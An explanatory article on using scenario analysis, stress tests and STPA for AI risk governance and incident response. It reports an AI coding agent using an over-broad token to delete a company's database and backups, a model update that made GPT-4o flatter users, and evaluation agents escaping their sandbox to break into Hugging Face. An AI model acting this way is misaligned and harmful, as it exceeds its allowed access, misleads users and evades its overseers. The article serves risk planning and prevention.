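# Scenario analysis as a tool for AI risk governance and incident response

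## What scenario analysis is and how it reached AI governance

Scenario analysis is a risk management method in which people describe, step by step, how an event could unfold and then work out whether their organisation could cope with it. Military planners, oil companies and banks used it long before it was applied to artificial intelligence. In AI governance (the rules, roles and checks by which organisations and governments manage AI systems), the event is usually a failure or misuse of a system, and the analysis follows it from the first fault through detection and decisions to the resulting losses.

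A case from April 2026 helps show what scenario analysis adds. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, was using Cursor, an AI coding agent that writes and runs code with little supervision. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database. This event would fit on one line of a risk register, a table many organisations keep with one line for each thing that could go wrong. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, is not much longer. According to its AI-generated summary, the agent misinterpreted a routine task and wiped the database and all backups in nine seconds, causing a 30-hour outage and significant data loss.

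Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, said the agent was working in a staging environment (a practice copy of the system) when it hit a mismatch in its login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume (quoted in Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, described what happened next in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token, a digital key, on the user's machine. The token gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also issued tokens with narrower access. The agent used it to send a delete command through an old interface that ran deletions immediately, whereas deletions made on Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. The command also made the backups look unavailable.

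*An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reported that car rental firms lost access to customer records and bookings. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reported that Railway's first messages suggested neither the database nor any backup could be recovered. After Crane reached Railway's chief executive, Railway restored the data within 30 minutes.

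The restoration took half an hour, but the outage lasted more than thirty hours. Much of the damage seems to have come from the time it took to reach someone who knew that the data still existed. A risk register line with a likelihood and an impact has no field for that delay. The OECD entry, dated before most of these details came out, lists the backups as lost. Anyone at PocketOS who had written out the sequence of events beforehand would have had to ask whom to call at Railway and whether there was a copy of the data that the token couldn't reach.

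### Scenarios and their neighbours

In scenario analysis, a scenario describes a sequence of causes, events and responses in order to test a plan, not to forecast what will happen. The simplest example in Airmic's *Scenario Analysis* (2023), a guide from the British association for risk and insurance managers, is a retailer asking what would happen if a warehouse had a major fire. Organisations often write several versions of the same scenario, from baseline through adverse and severe to compound.

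A stress test is a calculation or exercise that takes a scenario as its input and checks whether an organisation would withstand it. The term is most common in banking. *Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision* (2009), from the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervisors, describes it as an evaluation of a bank's finances under a "severe but plausible" scenario. A reverse stress test starts with the damage, such as insolvency, and identifies which scenarios would produce it.

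In a tabletop exercise, people talk through a scenario without using any live systems. The *CTEP Exercise Planner Handbook* (2023), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines it as a facilitated discussion of a scripted scenario, based on current policies and plans. The facilitator sets the scene and then gives updates. Participants discuss their own jobs. *Tabletop materials*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, specifies that they have roles and responsibilities in the plan under discussion.

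A point estimate is a single number for a risk, such as a probability or an expected annual loss. It lets a board rank unlike risks against each other, but it discards a lot of information. For example, a 1% chance each year of losing $10 million and a certain loss of $100,000 a year both have an expected annual loss of $100,000, but an organisation would prepare for them quite differently.

Airmic lists confusing scenarios with forecasts as a common mistake. A forecast succeeds if the predicted event happens, but a scenario can be useful even if the event never does. For example, a scenario about a warehouse fire is useful if it helps a retailer discover that its only spare stock is in the same building. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, note that there is little evidence that scenarios from this technique come true, and advise against relying on them as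 predictions. People disagree about whether scenarios should have probabilities, and Airmic's own guide is inconsistent. Airmic explains early on that scenarios do not typically have them, but in the guide's third stage each department is supposed to identify one.

Red-teaming looks for faults in a system by attacking it. Koessler and Schuett write that red teams adopt an attacker's mindset to test an organisation's security, and that AI companies also use the term for attempts to draw harmful outputs from a model. A red team at PocketOS might well have found the token's excessive permissions. It probably would not have found out how long the company would take to reach the right person at its cloud provider, because that weakness was in the incident response rather than the system.

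A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A scenario writer assumes the argument has failed somewhere and asks what happens next. Each can inform the other. For example, if a safety case depends on a human approving every deletion, a scenario can start with an unapproved deletion.

One more distinction runs through the literature, and the single word "scenario" tends to hide it. Exploratory scenarios ask what the world might look like. Koessler and Schuett suggest that AI developers write them about the pace of AI progress, competition between companies, or relations between the United States and China. Event scenarios ask what happens if this particular system fails. From the same authors come a leaked model, and a model that "escapes" onto the internet. An exploratory scenario informs strategy over years, while an event scenario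 tests whether named people with particular powers could handle a bad week. Event scenarios are the main subject here. (Usage varies. The Bank of England's *Stress testing* page applies "exploratory" to tests of a whole market or financial system.)

### From nuclear war to bank capital

Herman Kahn, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its military work, is usually credited with founding scenario analysis, as in SRI's *Scenario planning*. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) also names the French government and the US military as early users, and dates all three to the 1950s. Kahn's subject was nuclear war, and his two famous books, *On Thermonuclear War* and *Thinking about the Unthinkable*, appeared in 1960 and 1962 (Linda Hall Library, *Herman Kahn*, 2022).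 The method suited the subject because there was no record of past nuclear wars from which to estimate a frequency.

The oil company Shell took the method into business. Pierre Wack, an economist who directed Shell's business environment division from 1971 to 1981, described how in two *Harvard Business Review* articles. Shell had been planning from six-year projections that assumed existing trends would continue. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, recalled a first experiment in France that combined two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether the government would loosen its control of the oil market. The four resulting scenarios gave very little help with any decision. A later set for Shell's top managers was internally consistent and covered a wide span of futures, but it also led to no action.

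Wack's remedy was to study the actors and their interests. Iran's oil reserves, for example, would shrink relative to its production, so Iran had good reason to stop expanding output and push for higher prices. According to the journal's introduction, Shell's management was ready for the 1973 oil crisis, though not for its timing. This is weak evidence that scenarios improve results, since it comes from Wack, who ran the programme, and his editors, with no comparison group. The account of the early failures is easier to trust and more useful. In the sequel, published that November under the same main title, Wack (1985) recalled that when he heard a futurist present six scenarios, he called them beautifully written but "impenetrable".

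Basel II, the 2004 international framework for bank capital, applied scenario analysis to failures closer to those an AI system can cause. It covered operational risk, which is the risk of losses from failures in processes, people or systems, or from outside events. Banks that used their own models to set capital against such losses had to include expert scenarios as well as loss data, because the largest losses are too rare to provide much data.

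Most banks' stress tests performed badly in the 2008 financial crisis. The Basel Committee found that banks' "severe" scenarios had typically produced losses of no more than a quarter's earnings. Banks had relied on data from a long calm period. At some banks, the risk department ran the tests on its own, and the business side did not believe the results. When risk managers proposed harsher scenarios, boards and senior management often called them implausible.

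Organisations other than banks have that last problem too. Chermack and colleagues summarise a study of NASA's Johnson Space Center, where a team wrote scenarios in which private companies played a large part in human spaceflight. At a retreat in 2006, the centre's leaders rejected these scenarios and wrote their own versions, which were closer to the existing plan. Many of the leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic, though the rejected ideas did filter into the centre's strategy later. Organisations judge what is plausible largely from their own past, so a scenario that everyone involved finds comfortable is probably too mild.

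Supervisors responded to the crisis by making stress tests stricter and more routine. The Basel Committee's current guidance, *Stress testing* (2026), states that a narrative should explain how each scenario captures the risks, and that banks should document any important risk they leave out. Stress testing has also spread beyond credit and market losses. The Bank of England now runs separate stress tests for cyber attacks and other operational disruption.

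### How AI governance took it up

By 2023, researchers who had studied how older industries handle danger were introducing scenario analysis to AI developers. Koessler and Schuett, both at the Centre for the Governance of AI, reviewed risk assessment in finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and selected ten techniques, including scenario analysis, for companies that aim to build human-level AI. They rated scenario analysis "recommended", but strongly recommended risk matrices and structured expert surveys.

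In Koessler and Schuett's short procedure for emergencies, participants list worst cases, such as a leaked model, and trace what could follow from each, such as who might misuse the leaked copy. Then they draw up a response plan. Koessler and Schuett stop there because response planning falls outside risk assessment as they define it. That makes sense in a review of assessment techniques, but it leaves out the part on which PocketOS lost most of its thirty hours.

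Three years later, incident response had a much larger place. The second Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, made "societal resilience", which includes incident response, a fourth area of research beside risk assessment, development and control. The stated reason was that growing numbers of incidents showed that preventing harm was not enough. The document also says that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. Railway's narrower tokens are a small example. Scenario analysts therefore have to check whether a safeguard is switched on as well as whether it exists.

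### The stages of incident response

Incident response means preparing for failures and handling them once they begin. Standards divide it up slightly differently, but five stages are enough for most purposes: prepare, detect, contain, recover and learn. Nearly all of these stages can be dated in an April 2025 incident at OpenAI, which the company described in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). An update had made GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts.

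*Prepare* covers everything in place before the failure, including tests, backups, contact lists and the authority to shut something down. OpenAI had run automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users, and both looked good. None of its launch checks tested for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway.

*Detect* ends at the first alarm that someone recognises as a sign that something is wrong, and detection time runs from the start of the failure to that point. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April, and the problem was clear to OpenAI by Sunday 27 April, so detection took about three days. The testers were uneasy earlier, but this doesn't count as detection because no one with the power to stop the launch treated their unease as an alarm.

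To *contain* a failure is to stop it doing more harm, often before anyone understands the cause. Late on Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, which reduced the worst of the behaviour. To *recover* is to restore normal service. On Monday the company began returning to the previous version of the model, which took around 24 hours because it wanted to avoid breaking anything else.

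*Learn* means changing the preparation based on what happened. OpenAI published its account on 2 May, said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, and committed to letting behavioural problems block a launch even when the metrics look good.

OpenAI had days to work through these stages. At PocketOS, the deletion took nine seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene, so containment depended entirely on measures already in place. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to the interface the agent used, which gives customers two days to notice a deletion.

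## Building a scenario for an AI system

The PocketOS deletion is easy to follow because Crane and Railway published accounts of it. A scenario writer has to write the same kind of account before anything goes wrong.

In this example, a fictional retailer uses an AI agent to decide 10,000 refund requests a day, which average $80 each and total about $800,000. The agent reads the customer's message and the order record, applies the retailer's written refund policy, and then approves the request, refuses it or passes it to a member of staff. A standby agent from a second supplier can take over if the first one fails.

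### From the service to the timeline

The writer first chooses the service to protect, which usually isn't the AI system itself. For the invented retailer, that service is paying customers the refunds it owes them on time. If the writer names the agent instead, switching it off looks like a complete response, even though 10,000 people a day would still be waiting for an answer. Airmic recommends starting with the question the scenario should answer and checking the draft against it throughout. Here the question might be whether the retailer could keep paying correct refunds if its agent began making bad decisions.

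The next step is to list what the system can do and what it depends on. What it can do depends mostly on its permissions, as the token at PocketOS showed. The invented refund agent can instruct the payment system, write to customers and close a request. It depends on the first supplier's model, the order records, the text of the refund policy and the payment system. The standby agent uses the same order records and policy. It might also run on the same underlying model if both suppliers buy from one developer, and the retailer won't know unless it asks.

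The trigger is the event that sets off the failure, and the list of dependencies is a good place to look for one. A model update is a sensible first choice because updates are routine and OpenAI's sycophancy incident began with one. In the invented scenario, the first supplier updates its model at 9 a.m. on a Monday. The retailer's policy requires a photograph for any claim that an item arrived damaged, but after the update the agent stops asking for one and accepts the claim without it.

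The writer then works out the causal chain. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines scenario building as laying out the causal steps that link a hazard, meaning a source of risk, to a harm. It found that published AI scenarios tend to stick to one domain, such as cyber attacks, and don't usually cover the whole chain. Most of the chances to intervene are in the middle of the chain, which a scenario like "the model changes and the retailer loses money" leaves out.

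For each link, the writer names the control that should have stopped the failure there and gives a reason why it doesn't. If nobody can think of a believable reason, the chain ends at that link, and the control is probably strong enough for this trigger. For the invented retailer, the chain could look like this:

| What happens | Control that should stop it | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier updates the model | The retailer tests new versions before they go live | The supplier considers the update minor and gives no notice |
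| The agent approves damage claims without a photograph | The refund policy requires one | The agent is the only thing that applies the policy |
| The payment system sends the money | It blocks any refund larger than the price paid | Every wrong refund is within the price |
| Wrong approvals build up | Staff review a sample of decisions | They draw the sample from complaints |
| Someone suspects a fault | The standby agent can take over | Nobody knows who may order the switch |

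The sampling flaw is easy to overlook. Customers complain when the agent wrongly refuses them but rarely when they receive money they weren't due, so a fault that caused wrong refusals would probably come to light much sooner.

The writer also states who is affected. The invented retailer loses money on each wrong refund. Honest customers lose nothing at first, but if the retailer freezes all refunds while it investigates, they have to wait for theirs. Some people who received wrong refunds claimed them in good faith, and the retailer will have to decide whether to ask for the money back. The list of affected people is worth reviewing again with the response included, since the response can hurt people whom the original fault didn't.

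The last step is to write the timeline. If requests arrive evenly, the invented retailer's agent decides about 417 an hour, worth roughly $33,000. The writer chooses how many of these it gets wrong, and for how long, based on how severe the scenario should be, and can use the same chain of events for several versions. The timeline should fix when events outside the retailer's control happen, such as the update. The writer should label the times of the retailer's own actions as assumptions, because the test is supposed to check them. The start time also affects what the scenario tests. A fault on Friday evening, unlike one on Monday morning when the office is full, tests whether anyone is on call.

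### Scenarios too vague to test anything

A scenario such as "The refund AI malfunctions, causing financial loss and reputational damage" is too vague, because no answer to it can be wrong. Managers can reply that they would investigate, inform the people affected and restore the service, and their plan appears to work. If the scenario gives the full chain of events, they have to say who may order the switch to the standby agent, and "we would look into it" clearly fails. Before using a scenario, the writer can check that it is specific enough for some answers to fail.

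A vague scenario usually lacks a name, a quantity or a time. "Controls fail," for example, doesn't identify which control. If the scenario states only that "the team responds," no one finds out that the person who needs to act is on leave or lacks the password.

A scenario can also include too much. Airmic warns against overcomplicated scenarios, and against ones so large that the number of outcomes paralyses the leadership. It recommends splitting them. A company studying climate change, for example, could write one scenario about extreme weather and another about sea level. Similarly, "AI goes wrong in customer service" would be too large for the invented retailer, because refunds and delivery questions have different controls. A detail is worth adding if it could change what somebody does. The name of the engineer who released the update makes the story more realistic, but it doesn't affect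 what anyone does.

### Deriving scenarios from unsafe control actions

A writer who follows these steps still has to think of the triggers and the failing controls. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a more systematic way to find them. It treats a system as a set of controllers that give instructions and get information back. A controller can be a program, a person or a whole team. Safety engineers already use STPA widely in aviation, rail and the car industry (Mylius, 2025, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*). STPA has four stages.

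In the first step, analysts list the losses that the people involved would find unacceptable and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard in STPA is a state of the system that will cause a loss if conditions around it are bad enough. Analysts then restate each hazard as a constraint that rules it out. For the invented retailer, the hazard "the agent approves refunds that the policy forbids" becomes "the agent must not approve refunds that the policy forbids". Some constraints cover what must happen after prevention has failed. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) includes a constraint that if a model becomes more capable than its safeguards allow for, the system must detect the mismatch and either upgrade the safeguards or restrict the model.

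The second stage is to draw a diagram of who controls what. At the invented retailer, the supplier can change the model, the agent instructs the payment system, and an operations manager can switch to the standby agent. The diagram also shows what information each of them gets back. The manager sees complaints and total spending, for example, but not the supplier's release notes.

In the third stage, analysts look for unsafe control actions, which are instructions that would lead to a hazard in some situation. They ask four things about each instruction:

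- What if the controller doesn't give it?
- What if the controller gives it and that causes a hazard?
- What if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order?
- What if it lasts too long or stops too soon?

*STPA Scenarios New Approach*, a set of slides by Thomas from MIT, gives the example of a car's computer commanding a shift into park while the car is moving. The invented refund agent could fail to approve a refund that the retailer owes, approve one that it doesn't owe, or approve one before the goods come back. The operations manager could fail to order the switch to the standby agent, order it needlessly, order it three days late, or switch back before the supplier has fixed the fault. STPA treats the manager's delay the same way as the agent's error, which is a large part of its appeal for testing governance as well as software.

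The fourth stage produces the loss scenarios, which explain why each unsafe control action might happen. Often a controller has inaccurate information about what it controls. The invented retailer's manager, for example, might wrongly believe that the payment system checks for photographs. But *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) explains that a loss can occur even when every component works properly. Suppose the retailer's warehouse software marks an item as returned when the customer prints a postage label, and the agent issues refunds for items marked as returned. A customer could print the label, keep the item and collect the money. A search for faulty parts would miss this problem because both programs work as their designers intended.

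Thomas recommends starting with a few broad scenarios and adding detail only where no solution has turned up. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025), a later set of slides, reports on tests of a more formal version of the fourth stage. The formal version was more rigorous and repeatable and often caught previously unknown flaws, but its extra rules took longer to teach.

Mylius applied STPA to frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models. Mylius started from a published sketch of a safety case for an AI company that uses an agent of unknown trustworthiness in its own research, listed six possible losses, focused on the theft of confidential material, and wrote loss scenarios for four unsafe control actions. In one scenario, which has little to do with AI, the team in charge notices a problem but delays shutting the agent down because the company wants the research finished and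 the security staff lack the authority to insist. Causes in the other scenarios include a software bug, a missing check that an instruction had worked, and a mistaken assumption about a human reviewer. Mylius concluded that STPA can identify causes that less structured methods may miss, and suggested that developers use it to check whether their existing safety work has gaps.

The evidence for this is fairly weak. The safety case was a sketch that was not meant to be exhaustive, so gaps in it were easy to find. No other team used ordinary brainstorming on the same problem for comparison, and the system existed only on paper. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes and recommends a pilot inside a real company.

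The best practical evidence Mylius cites is a pilot at Google on the reliability of its services. Two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects whose earlier discovery would likely have prevented at least four major incidents. That would be an excellent result for the effort, but the judgement that the incidents were preventable was made in hindsight, and one of the two people who wrote up the pilot also co-wrote the STPA handbook.

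The usual objection to STPA is the effort it takes. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes it as labour-intensive, reliant on experts and mainly used where lives are at stake. Mylius answers that analysts can start with the worst losses, and that language models could do some of the work because STPA splits it into small, well-defined tasks. A full analysis would probably be excessive for the invented retailer, but asking the four questions about its most important instructions might take only an afternoon and would have a good chance of revealing that nobody knows who is authorised to order the switch.

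### Starting from a real incident

Past incidents are another source of scenarios, and boards find it harder to dismiss something that has already happened. In July 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for cybersecurity skills got out of their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face reported the intrusion, and OpenAI said the following week that its models were responsible, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026).

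The agents also attacked OpenAI's own research infrastructure, and OpenAI later identified other organisations whose credentials they had used. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI*, reported that the company called the incident a "warning shot". In its technical report, OpenAI concluded that security controls should be independent of one another, so that a single failure doesn't disable both prevention and detection. It also reported that the guardrails in its public products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. OpenAI had switched off certain safeguards for the evaluation to measure the models' full abilities. It has since promised closer monitoring and a centralised incident response process.

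A company that hosts other people's files could use the incident almost as it stands. In the base version, another firm's test agents get into its systems, it notices, and the other firm comes forward about a week later. The scenario writer then changes one condition:

- **Nobody comes forward.** The company has to decide what to tell its customers without knowing who was behind the intrusion or why.
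- **The intrusion starts on a holiday weekend.** The other firm still comes forward, but the company may not have noticed anything by then.
- **The agents belong to the company.** It now has to stop its own test, find out whom the agents have harmed and tell them.

The writer starts each version from the original scenario and changes only one condition. If two conditions changed at once and the plan failed, it would be hard to know which change caused the failure. Combinations are worth testing once the single changes are understood.

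The method also works for organisations very different from those in the incident. Suppose the agents had broken into the invented retailer's first supplier. The supplier phones the retailer on a day when every refund looks normal, and the retailer has to decide from that call alone whether to switch to the standby agent.

The weakness of this approach is that the writer stays close to what has already happened. STPA helps because it can find failures that have no precedent. Mylius suggests that STPA analysts, in turn, use incident reports to check whether the causal paths in their analysis are realistic.

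### What banks record and what the EU asks for

Banks and other financial firms have been writing AI scenarios for long enough to have a standard format. The banking association ORX collected scenarios from its subscribers and mapped their components. ORX's *AI Scenario Development Handbook* (2024) sorts these components into five categories: event, causes, impacts, controls and drivers (the factors that determine how large an impact is). It also contains four full examples and converts five news stories about AI into scenarios.

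Most of this matches the construction steps. For the invented retailer, the event is the agent approving refunds that the policy forbids. The causes include the update and the missing notice, the controls are the ones in the table, and the impacts are lost money and disruption to customers. The drivers are a useful addition. They include the number of requests an hour, the average refund of $80, the share of wrong decisions and the hours until someone stops the agent. The retailer can't do much about the first two during an incident, but it can stop the agent sooner. ORX links each impact to its drivers, which makes the loss easier to estimate later.

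A shared format makes scenarios easier to compare and review. However, ORX built its guidance on what its subscribers were already writing about, so a bank that follows it closely may miss the same risks as the rest of the industry.

Scenario writing is now part of how developers of the most advanced AI models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They can meet their obligations under the Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary. Thirteen independent experts drafted the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The code's scenario requirement is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, whose drafters assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. The invented retailer would not be one of them, though the developer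 of the model behind its agent might be.

The duty itself, Measure 2.2, is a single sentence. Signatories "will develop appropriate systemic risk scenarios" for each systemic risk they identify, and the number and level of detail must be appropriate too. Systemic risks are, roughly, large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. Every signatory has to cover four of them:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
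- loss of control over a model
- large-scale cyber attacks
- harmful manipulation of people

Signatories also have to identify any others that their model poses.

The word "appropriate" is vague, and the measure doesn't require a causal chain, a failed control or a timeline, so a signatory could try to satisfy it with something close to "the refund AI malfunctions". GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that developers have considerable discretion in how they evaluate and document biological risks, and that their evaluations are hard to compare as a result. Scenarios are probably even harder to compare because they don't produce scores.

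Other parts of the chapter put some pressure on developers to write better scenarios. Signatories have to base their risk modelling on the scenarios, and then estimate the probability and severity of harm. When they test a model for dangerous abilities, they have to get at least as much out of it as the attackers in the relevant scenario could. Testers can't tell whether they have done so if the scenario doesn't identify the attackers.

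But developers also have an incentive to write broad scenarios. A developer can skip independent external evaluation of a risk if its new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. One condition is that the developer doesn't foresee any materially different scenario for the new model, which is easier to claim if the original scenarios were broad. Another is that the new model scores no higher on the relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. This second condition limits the scope for abuse.

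The EU's AI Office can now enforce the underlying obligations. Its powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and it sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). For each model, signatories to the Code must give the Office a report that includes the results of their risk modelling. The list of contents doesn't mention the scenarios by name, but a description of how the developer identified its risks would arguably have to include them.

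The Code also affects who writes the scenario. Under the arrangement it presumes adequate, the executive who supports and monitors risk management, including risk assessments, must not also run research or product development. The executives who run those activities own the risks and manage the response to serious incidents. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies this division of responsibilities as the part of the Code's commitment on responsibility that most needs clarifying. The separation protects the assessment from commercial pressure, but it could also lead the business side to distrust the results, as happened at some banks before 2008. A developer can reduce that risk by having the people who would manage the incident check the draft scenario's causal chain.

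## Setting baseline, adverse, severe and compound levels

The invented retailer's timeline still lacks figures for how many requests the agent gets wrong and for how long. Setting these at several levels helps the writer find the point at which the organisation's plans stop working.

The first three level names are familiar from US bank regulation. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 originally required stress tests with at least three scenarios: baseline, adverse and severely adverse, according to a 2019 Federal Reserve notice. The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) defined the baseline as conditions that reflect the consensus economic outlook. The Federal Reserve kept the "severely adverse" label for its 2026 test, which starts from a hypothetical global recession. These levels mostly describe the economy, whereas levels for an AI system describe a fault and the organisation's own controls, so each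 organisation has to set them for itself.

### What changes between levels

A writer can make a scenario worse by enlarging the fault, letting more controls fail, making it last longer, or adding a second failure that overlaps with the first. For the invented retailer, with its 10,000 requests a day, the levels are:

| Level | What happens | Wrong approvals | Duration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
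| Baseline | The agent makes its ordinary errors | 0.5% of all requests, or 50 a day | Ongoing | No fixed total |
| Adverse | A model update makes the agent too lenient | 5%, or 500 a day | 3 days | 1,500 |
| Severe | The feed of customer records, including orders, becomes corrupted | 30%, or 3,000 a day | 14 days | 42,000 |
| Compound | The severe case happens, and then the standby agent is unavailable too | 30% until the retailer stops the agent | 14 days, then 15 more | 42,000, plus 150,000 requests with no agent to decide them |

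The baseline is above zero because the retailer already expects and tolerates some errors. The other levels are judged against it, because an alarm set at 50 wrong approvals a day would go off constantly.

In the adverse case, the retailer's controls work, but late. Someone notices the rise, and after three days the retailer switches to the standby agent.

The severe case produces 28 times as many wrong approvals as the adverse one. Extending the adverse case to 84 days would give the same total but test something quite different. Switching to the standby agent ends the problem in the adverse case but not in the severe one, because there the standby agent reads the same corrupted records. Going back to the previous version of the model doesn't help either, since the model isn't at fault. Staff check refunds against those records too, so if the feed marks unreturned items as returned, a wrong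 approval looks right to them. A retailer therefore couldn't prepare for the severe case by assigning more people to its adverse plan.

After 14 days, the retailer discovers the corruption and turns the main agent off until it understands the cause. It plans to run the standby agent on a checked copy of the records, but in the compound case the standby agent is unavailable for the next 15 days. Each failure makes the other harder to deal with, because the retailer now has to process refunds by hand, make customers wait, or restart the main agent before it knows what went wrong.

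Some practitioners object to setting severity levels in advance. Steven Hine, who works in operational resilience, argued in Risk and Resilience Hub's *Scenario Testing* (2026) that scenario writers can choose plausible conditions but only discover the severity by running the test. His example is the loss of an important supplier for 24 hours. The loss sounds moderate, but manual queues grow, approvals pile up and the firm misses later deadlines. If the firm had labelled the scenario "moderate", it probably wouldn't have tested it seriously. Hine also thinks teams who decide the severity beforehand tend to design tests they can pass.

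The example is hypothetical, but the warning seems right, particularly for AI systems whose failures are unfamiliar. Organisations still need to decide what to test first. A reasonable compromise is to treat the label as a guess and change it if the test goes worse than expected.

### Impact tolerances

An organisation needs a limit to judge whether a failure is too severe. Two UK financial regulators, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), call this limit an impact tolerance. Since 31 March 2025, firms under their operational resilience rules have had to be able to keep each important service within its impact tolerance during "severe but plausible" disruption. The invented retailer isn't a financial firm, so these rules don't apply to it, but it can use the same method.

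The PRA's *Operational resilience* (2022) defines an impact tolerance as the maximum tolerable disruption to an important service, measured in time and, where useful, in other ways. A firm can find it by imagining the service down for a given period, judging the harm, and lengthening the period until the harm becomes too great. This threshold depends on the regulator. For the PRA, it is mainly a risk to the firm's soundness, insurance policyholders or financial stability. The FCA's *Operational resilience* (2026) includes "intolerable harm" to any client.

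These limits can differ for the same service. In one of the PRA's examples, a firm that holds securities for asset managers judges that its customers would be harmed after six hours of disruption, while its own soundness would be at risk after eight.

Firms have to set the tolerance without considering what might cause a disruption or how likely it is. This rule is sensible because how long customers can wait for their money doesn't depend on how reliable the agent is. A firm that considered probability could also set too generous a limit because it trusted its systems.

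An impact tolerance also differs from a target for restarting the service. The FCA's *Operational resilience*, a set of observations from before the 2025 deadline, notes that firms usually have a backlog to clear when the service returns. If the invented retailer's refunds stopped for three days, 30,000 requests would be waiting when refunds resumed.

For AI systems, the most useful part of the rules is probably the passage on integrity. The PRA doesn't count a service that keeps running with insufficient integrity as within its tolerance. It also accepts that continuing a service can do more harm than suspending it, for example when a firm can't be sure the underlying data are right. In the severe case, the invented agent answers every customer on time for 14 days, so a tolerance measured only in hours of downtime wouldn't be breached. The FCA found that firms had mostly set their tolerances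 in time alone, and suggested adding measures such as transaction values and estimated losses.

Suppose the invented retailer sets two limits: no customer waits more than seven days for a refund decision, and no single failure causes more than 10,000 wrong approvals. The adverse case stays within both limits. The severe case exceeds the limit on wrong approvals on the fourth day. The compound case also exceeds the limit on waiting time, unless staff can clear enough requests by hand.

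### Arguing that a scenario is plausible

The UK regulators deliberately left "severe but plausible" undefined, according to the Investment Association's *Operational resilience* (2024), a guide from the trade body for British investment managers. This lets the standard change as threats change, but the association found that its members interpreted it in different ways. Some firms had also confused it with "extreme but plausible", a phrase the Bank of England applies to financial market infrastructure. Both phrases mean the same level of severity, and the word "extreme" comes from European legislation.

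The association's guide distinguishes plausibility from probability, since a scenario can be plausible even if it is very unlikely. Similarly, the PRA doesn't expect firms to spend much time on the relative probability of incidents. This helps with a new AI system, where there may be no data from which to estimate a probability. But a writer still has to persuade a sceptical board that the scenario is plausible.

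The easiest way to set a severity level is to point to a precedent. The PRA suggests looking at incidents and near misses inside the firm, elsewhere in finance and in other industries. The FCA named several incidents from 2025 as severe but plausible scenarios that firms should consider, including outages at Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Cloudflare and cyber attacks on the retailers M&S and the Co-op.

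Adding a believable cause makes a scenario more realistic and can change the response. If a team is absent because of illness, for example, other teams may soon fall ill too. The Investment Association recommends including a cause, but it prefers to start from the effect, such as the loss of a key system, because the service has to survive the effect.

Writers can also compare their durations with what their peers consider reasonable. A working group of 14 investment firms, supported by the consultancy PwC, produced a library of scenarios for the Investment Association, each with a short and a long duration. A scenario that lasts less than the short duration may not be severe enough, and one that lasts more than the long duration starts to become implausible.

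The library is a useful check on the invented retailer's figures, which are at or above the top of its ranges. The range for corruption of critical data is 24 to 48 hours, far below the severe case's 14 days. The range for a cyber attack that breaches the data is 72 hours to two weeks, so 14 days is at the top. For the standby agent, an ordinary outage at a smaller technology supplier lasts 24 to 48 hours, while a cyber attack on a supplier lasts up to two weeks, one day less than the compound case's 15 days.

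The 14 days are easier to defend than the comparison suggests, because a firm starts repairing corrupted data once it knows about the corruption, and the retailer doesn't know. Danmarks Nationalbank's *Stress Test of Operational Resilience* (2026) describes a closely parallel test that the Danish central bank and the country's financial supervisor ran in 2025 with 11 large participants from the financial sector. In its scenario, an attacker gradually manipulated trading data for weeks before anyone discovered it. That scenario was also invented, so it doesn't prove that this happens, but the participating firms helped write it and presumably found it credible. The 15 days need a more specific justification, such as a ransomware attack on the second supplier that forces it to rebuild its systems.

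Firms have a reason to set the bar for plausibility too high. They have to stay within their tolerances in every severe but plausible scenario, so the easiest way to comply is to decide that a difficult scenario isn't plausible. The Investment Association reports that the FCA had seen scenarios that were not severe enough. The association's members also worried that severity could rise without limit if regulators always wanted scenarios that broke the tolerance.

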